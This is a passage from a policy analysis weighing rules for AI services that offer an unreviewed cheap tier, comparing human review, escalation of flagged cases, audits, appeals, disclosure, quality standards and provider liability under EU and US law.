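| Escalation of a flagged fifth | 20,000 | $0.2 million | 1,680 | $0.84 million |
| Random audit, then correction for everyone affected | 2,000 | $0.06 million | About 2,000 | $0.5 million |
| Free appeal | 2,000 | $0.02 million | 600 | $0.15 million |
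| Provider pays for every error | 20,000 | $0.2 million | 1,680 | $0.84 million, and the firm repays the other $1.16 million |
| Plain disclosure | 2,000 | $0.02 million | 48 | $0.24 million |

The escalation row assumes that the flagged fifth contains 70% of the errors, slightly less than the three quarters assumed earlier. The rows for audits, appeals and disclosure depend on further assumptions, explained below. Different assumptions could easily change the ranking.

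### Human review for everyone

This rule protects people who would never suspect a mistake, but the net gain is only $200,000, or $2 per user. If reviewers change just one right answer in 240 to a wrong one, they create 400 new errors and the gain disappears. The German bankers made this kind of change to about one right answer in five.

The firm pays for the reviews at first but will probably pass the $10 on to its customers, including those with little at stake. It can also cut the cost to $2 by giving reviewers two minutes per case instead of ten, which makes the review less thorough but still leaves a record that a person approved every result. A regulator could test for this by adding cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. With about 370 such cases, it could estimate the share of errors reviewers catch to within five percentage points, and the reviews would cost less than $4,000.

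### Escalation and the other 80,000 cases

In the flagged fifth, 14% of results are wrong, so the firm spends about $119 for each error it corrects. Only 1.5% of the other 80,000 results are wrong. Reviewing all of them as well would cost $0.8 million and prevent $0.36 million in losses, or about $1,111 for each $500 error corrected. If every dollar counts equally, the firm should stop at the flagged fifth. The extra reviews are worthwhile only if a dollar of those losses counts for about 2.2 times as much as a dollar spent on reviewing.

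A weight that high is defensible for some users. Suppose someone has $600 to spare, and each halving of that money hurts as much as the last. Losing $500 then does them as much harm as 1,075 people in the same position losing $1 each, which gives a weight of 2.15. With $1,000 to spare, the weight is only 1.4. If a quarter of users had $600 and the rest had plenty, the average weight would be about 1.3, too low to justify review for everyone.

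The weight would be much higher if wealthier customers or taxpayers paid for the reviews, since a dollar matters less to them. But the same reasoning supports giving poor users the $10 in cash. A review of an unflagged case is worth only about $9 to the person with $600, so they would be slightly better off with the cash.

Knock-on losses are a better reason for the extra reviews. In the earlier eviction example, where the error ends up costing $3,000, reviewing an unflagged case costs $10 and saves the user $27 on average. A rule could therefore require review for users who would struggle to absorb a loss, even when the software flags nothing. The volunteer tax programme does something similar by reviewing every return and serving mainly people with low incomes. To apply such a rule, a commercial firm would need to know its customers' finances, which many people would rather not disclose.

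All of this depends on the software flagging cases well. If it flags them no better than chance, the flagged fifth contains only 20% of the errors, so reviewing it costs $0.2 million and prevents $0.24 million in losses. Reviewing the other 80,000 cases is then also worthwhile, since it prevents $0.96 million in losses for $0.8 million. Reviewing those other cases breaks even when the flagged fifth contains a third of the errors.

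A firm can't tell whether its flagging works by looking only at the flagged cases. It could have reviewers check 2,000 random unflagged cases for $20,000. They would find about 18 errors if the flagging worked as assumed and about 48 if it were useless. Without such a check, a firm can comply on paper by setting the threshold so that the software flags almost nothing, or by flagging easy cases to fill a quota.

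### Audits that correct everyone affected

Random audits work best when many users suffer from the same fault. Suppose half of the 4,000 errors come from four software faults that each affect 500 people. Reviewers check 2,000 random cases for $20,000. About ten of them will involve each fault, so reviewers who catch 60% of errors will almost certainly notice it. The firm then has to find and correct everyone affected, which costs $40,000 at an assumed $20 each. If half of the loss is still reversible by then, users save about $0.5 million.

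The duty to correct everyone provides nearly all the benefit. Without it, the same audit would fix only about 48 errors. Correcting everyone worked well in Texas, which gave credit to every student who had typed an acceptable answer that the marking rules had missed.

The audit misses almost all errors that affect only one person. It can also miss a widespread fault if all the reviewers tend to overlook it. The firm pays for the audit and could most easily comply in name only by recording every error it finds as a one-off. An independent auditor with access to the firm's data would make this harder.

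### Appeals and plain notices

Suppose a quarter of the 4,000 wronged users appeal, along with 1,000 people whose results were right. Reviewing the appeals costs the firm $20,000 and corrects 600 errors. If half of the loss from those errors can still be reversed, users save $150,000. The 3,000 wronged users who don't appeal get nothing. A firm can also comply in name only by hiding the appeal form or showing the reviewer only the information the software used. This is a risk even under Europe's free-review laws.

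Disclosure is cheaper still. A useful notice would tell users that no person will check the result, how often results are wrong and who pays for a mistake. Suppose 2% of users have $5,000 at stake and the notice persuades them to buy the $60 review. Together they pay $120,000, and the reviewers correct 48 errors worth $240,000. The notice doesn't protect people who don't read it or can't afford the review. A vague warning that AI can make mistakes would technically comply, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to pay for a check.

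The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act's transparency duties, including this one, have generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe notes that this summer's amendments didn't change that date. But a company can tell users they are dealing with an AI system without telling them whether anyone has checked their results.

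### When a quality floor helps buyers

Economists have studied minimum standards for decades, mostly for the work of professionals. Hayne Leland's 1979 paper *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* examined markets in which buyers can't judge quality and so pay for the average. Suppose a careful tax service costs $30 per customer to run and is worth $50, while a careless one costs $5 and is worth $15. If two thirds of the services are careless, customers who can't tell them apart will pay at most about $27. The careful services lose money at that price and close. Banning the careless ones would bring the careful ones back and raise the total gain per customer from $10 to $20.

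Leland found that a minimum standard helps only in some markets. It is more likely to help when quality matters a lot, extra quality costs little, demand doesn't fall much as the price rises, and few people value the low-quality version. He also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. According to Healthcare Economist, a blog, Leland accepted that certification, which informs buyers without banning anyone, would probably be better than licensing. Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, changed an assumption about suppliers' costs and overturned several of Leland's conclusions. The fact that buyers can't judge quality therefore doesn't by itself justify a minimum standard.

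Leland's conditions favour a minimum quality standard for the AI itself, because better software costs almost nothing to copy. They favour compulsory human review less, because a reviewer's time is expensive and many Base tier users value the unreviewed version.

A minimum standard can also stop a seller from deliberately making the cheap version worse. In the earlier example of a monopolist with equal numbers of keen and indifferent buyers, the seller supplied 6 units of quality in the cheap version, when 10 would have been efficient. If a regulator required 10, the seller would still offer the cheap version, though its profit would fall by about 7%. If the regulator required more than 12, the seller would drop the cheap version. Keen buyers gain most from the 10-unit minimum, because the seller has to give them a bigger discount on the good version to stop them from switching to the improved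 cheap one. Indifferent buyers get more quality, but the higher price they pay cancels the benefit.

Competition can spread the gains from a minimum standard more widely. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that choose a quality level and then compete on price. The firms normally keep their products far apart in quality to avoid undercutting each other. A minimum standard forces the worst firms to improve, which narrows the gap and intensifies price competition. The better firms then raise their own quality to reduce that competition. Ronnen shows that a well-chosen standard makes society better off even if the extra quality benefits only the buyer.

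In Ronnen's model, quality is a fixed cost, like developing better software. Human reviewers are paid for each case, so the result applies less directly to them. The result also depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that when firms compete on quantity instead of price, even a mild minimum standard reduces total welfare.

### Who might lose the only service they can afford

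In the tax example, a customer with only $15 gets no service once the careless firms have gone. Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, found that licensing tends to help buyers who care a lot about quality and hurt those who don't. In a separate paper on reputation, Shapiro concluded that even the best possible standard generally removes products that some people would like to buy. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that actual licensing rules cost 12% of the value the affected occupations create, with consumers bearing 30% of that loss.

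In the invented service, the harm from even a small share of users leaving could outweigh the benefit of reviewing everyone. Reviewing everyone makes the average user $2 better off. Suppose one user in ten leaves because they can't afford the extra $10 or don't believe the review is worth it. The remaining 90,000 gain $180,000 in total. If the 10,000 who left were each getting more than $18 of value from the service, their combined loss is greater than that gain.

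Some of those people may be better off without the service, but the group may also include the poorest users, who have the strongest case for protection. Escalation reduces the problem because it costs only $2 per user when the firm spreads the cost over all users. A public subsidy would reduce the problem further.

### Making the provider pay

As in the earlier example, a firm that must pay for every error has a reason to review the risky cases. Reviews and compensation would cost it $2.0 million if it reviewed no cases, $1.8 million if it reviewed every case and $1.36 million if it reviewed only the flagged fifth. If it raised its price by $13.60 to cover the cost, users would get full protection against an average loss of $20. But people who can't afford the higher price would still lose the service, and users would have less reason to check for obvious mistakes.

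The incentive weakens quickly if few losses lead to successful claims. When users recover less than about 24% of what they lose, even reviewing the flagged fifth costs the firm more than it saves. Many users never notice an error or can't prove what caused it, so a firm could be fully liable legally and still check nothing. Compulsory insurance would provide money for claims if the firm goes bankrupt, but it wouldn't help users discover their losses. A firm could also meet the requirement with a policy that excludes the most likely claims.

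### Europe's new liability law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for harm from defective products, including software and AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a date clarified in the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 law.

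The directive covers software that a business supplies for free, so it protects users of a free Base tier as well as paying customers. A company can't escape this liability through its terms of service. The injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. It can also presume one if the person shows that a defect is likely but proving it would be excessively difficult for technical reasons. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

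The biggest gap is financial loss. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data. It also covers income lost because of an injury, but not money lost only because the advice was wrong. The table applies the directive to errors like those in the American cases, as if they had happened in the EU with a new product.

| Error | Does the directive cover it? |
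|---|---|
| A heart monitor misses an abnormal rhythm and the user has a stroke | Probably, if the monitor was defective |
| Software renews a drug at an unsafe dose and the patient bleeds | Probably, if the software was defective |
| A translation app gets a dose wrong and the patient is harmed | Perhaps, but the maker could argue that a translation is information, which isn't a product |
| An AI adviser recommends selling the wrong fund and the client pays extra tax | No |
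| A tax assistant misstates a rule and the user pays a penalty | No |
| A platform wrongly bans a shop and its owner loses income | No |

Selling a better upgrade doesn't amount to admitting that the Base tier is defective, because under the directive, a better product on the market isn't enough to make another one defective. Courts also consider how a company presents its product, so a clear notice that no person checks the results could lower the level of safety that users are entitled to expect.

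The directive doesn't apply to services as such. If a doctor in the Reviewed tier misreads a heart trace, the patient has to bring a claim under national law and may have to prove carelessness. But the software's maker remains fully liable for a defect in the software, even if the reviewer also made a mistake.

Each EU country must write the directive into its own law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still had no bill in parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country acts, injured people there may struggle to use the new rules against a private company.

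A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims over harm from AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But fines under the AI Act go to public budgets, so they don't compensate the person who lost money.

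### American contracts and shrinking insurance

American customers who lose only money usually have to rely on their contract, because courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. The companies write those contracts, and Intuit makes customers responsible for relying on its digital assistants, while M1 bars class actions. Banks are also trying to avoid such losses. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give another company's AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

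Even a firm that accepts liability may not have insurance to pay for it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through two common types of business insurance, general liability (which covers injury and property damage) and professional liability (which covers mistakes in expert work). ISO, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has written a generative AI exclusion that is already on thousands of general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, August 2026) adds that no state-approved product yet replaces the lost cover.

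Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), so insurers and customers could end up disputing claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, told Saini (2026) that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh sells insurance, so it has an interest in keeping the cover available.

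These exclusions make it riskier to require insurance. If few insurers will sell the cover, requiring it could shut down small providers and leave the market to companies rich enough to pay claims themselves. The EU directive doesn't require manufacturers to buy insurance.

### Human oversight under the AI Act and state law

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty in July. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices. The duty was originally due to apply to the first group from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt.

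Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company starts selling an exam-marking engine in November 2027, a private school could keep using it indefinitely without the oversight duties, as long as the design stays much the same. If the company intended the engine for public authorities, it would have to comply by August 2030.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists exam scoring, recruitment and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. It doesn't list investment advice, tax preparation or translation, so many Base tiers would probably fall outside the duty.

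Even where the duty applies, it generally doesn't require a person to check each result. The text of article 14, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can understand its limits, monitor it and stay aware of automation bias. A provider could try to meet the last requirement with a paragraph in the manual. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper, argues that this requirement is hard to enforce. It also criticises the act for focusing on providers when the reviewer's working conditions matter too. The organisation using the system, not the provider, decides how long reviewers get for each case.

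American states have started to create rights to appeal automated decisions. California approved privacy regulations in 2025 that let people opt out of some automated decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Colorado passed a broader right of appeal in 2024, with human review where technically feasible, but postponed it in 2025 while businesses pressed for a rewrite. Both states' rules cover decisions that a company makes about someone, so they offer little to a person whose tax software or heart monitor gives them a wrong answer.
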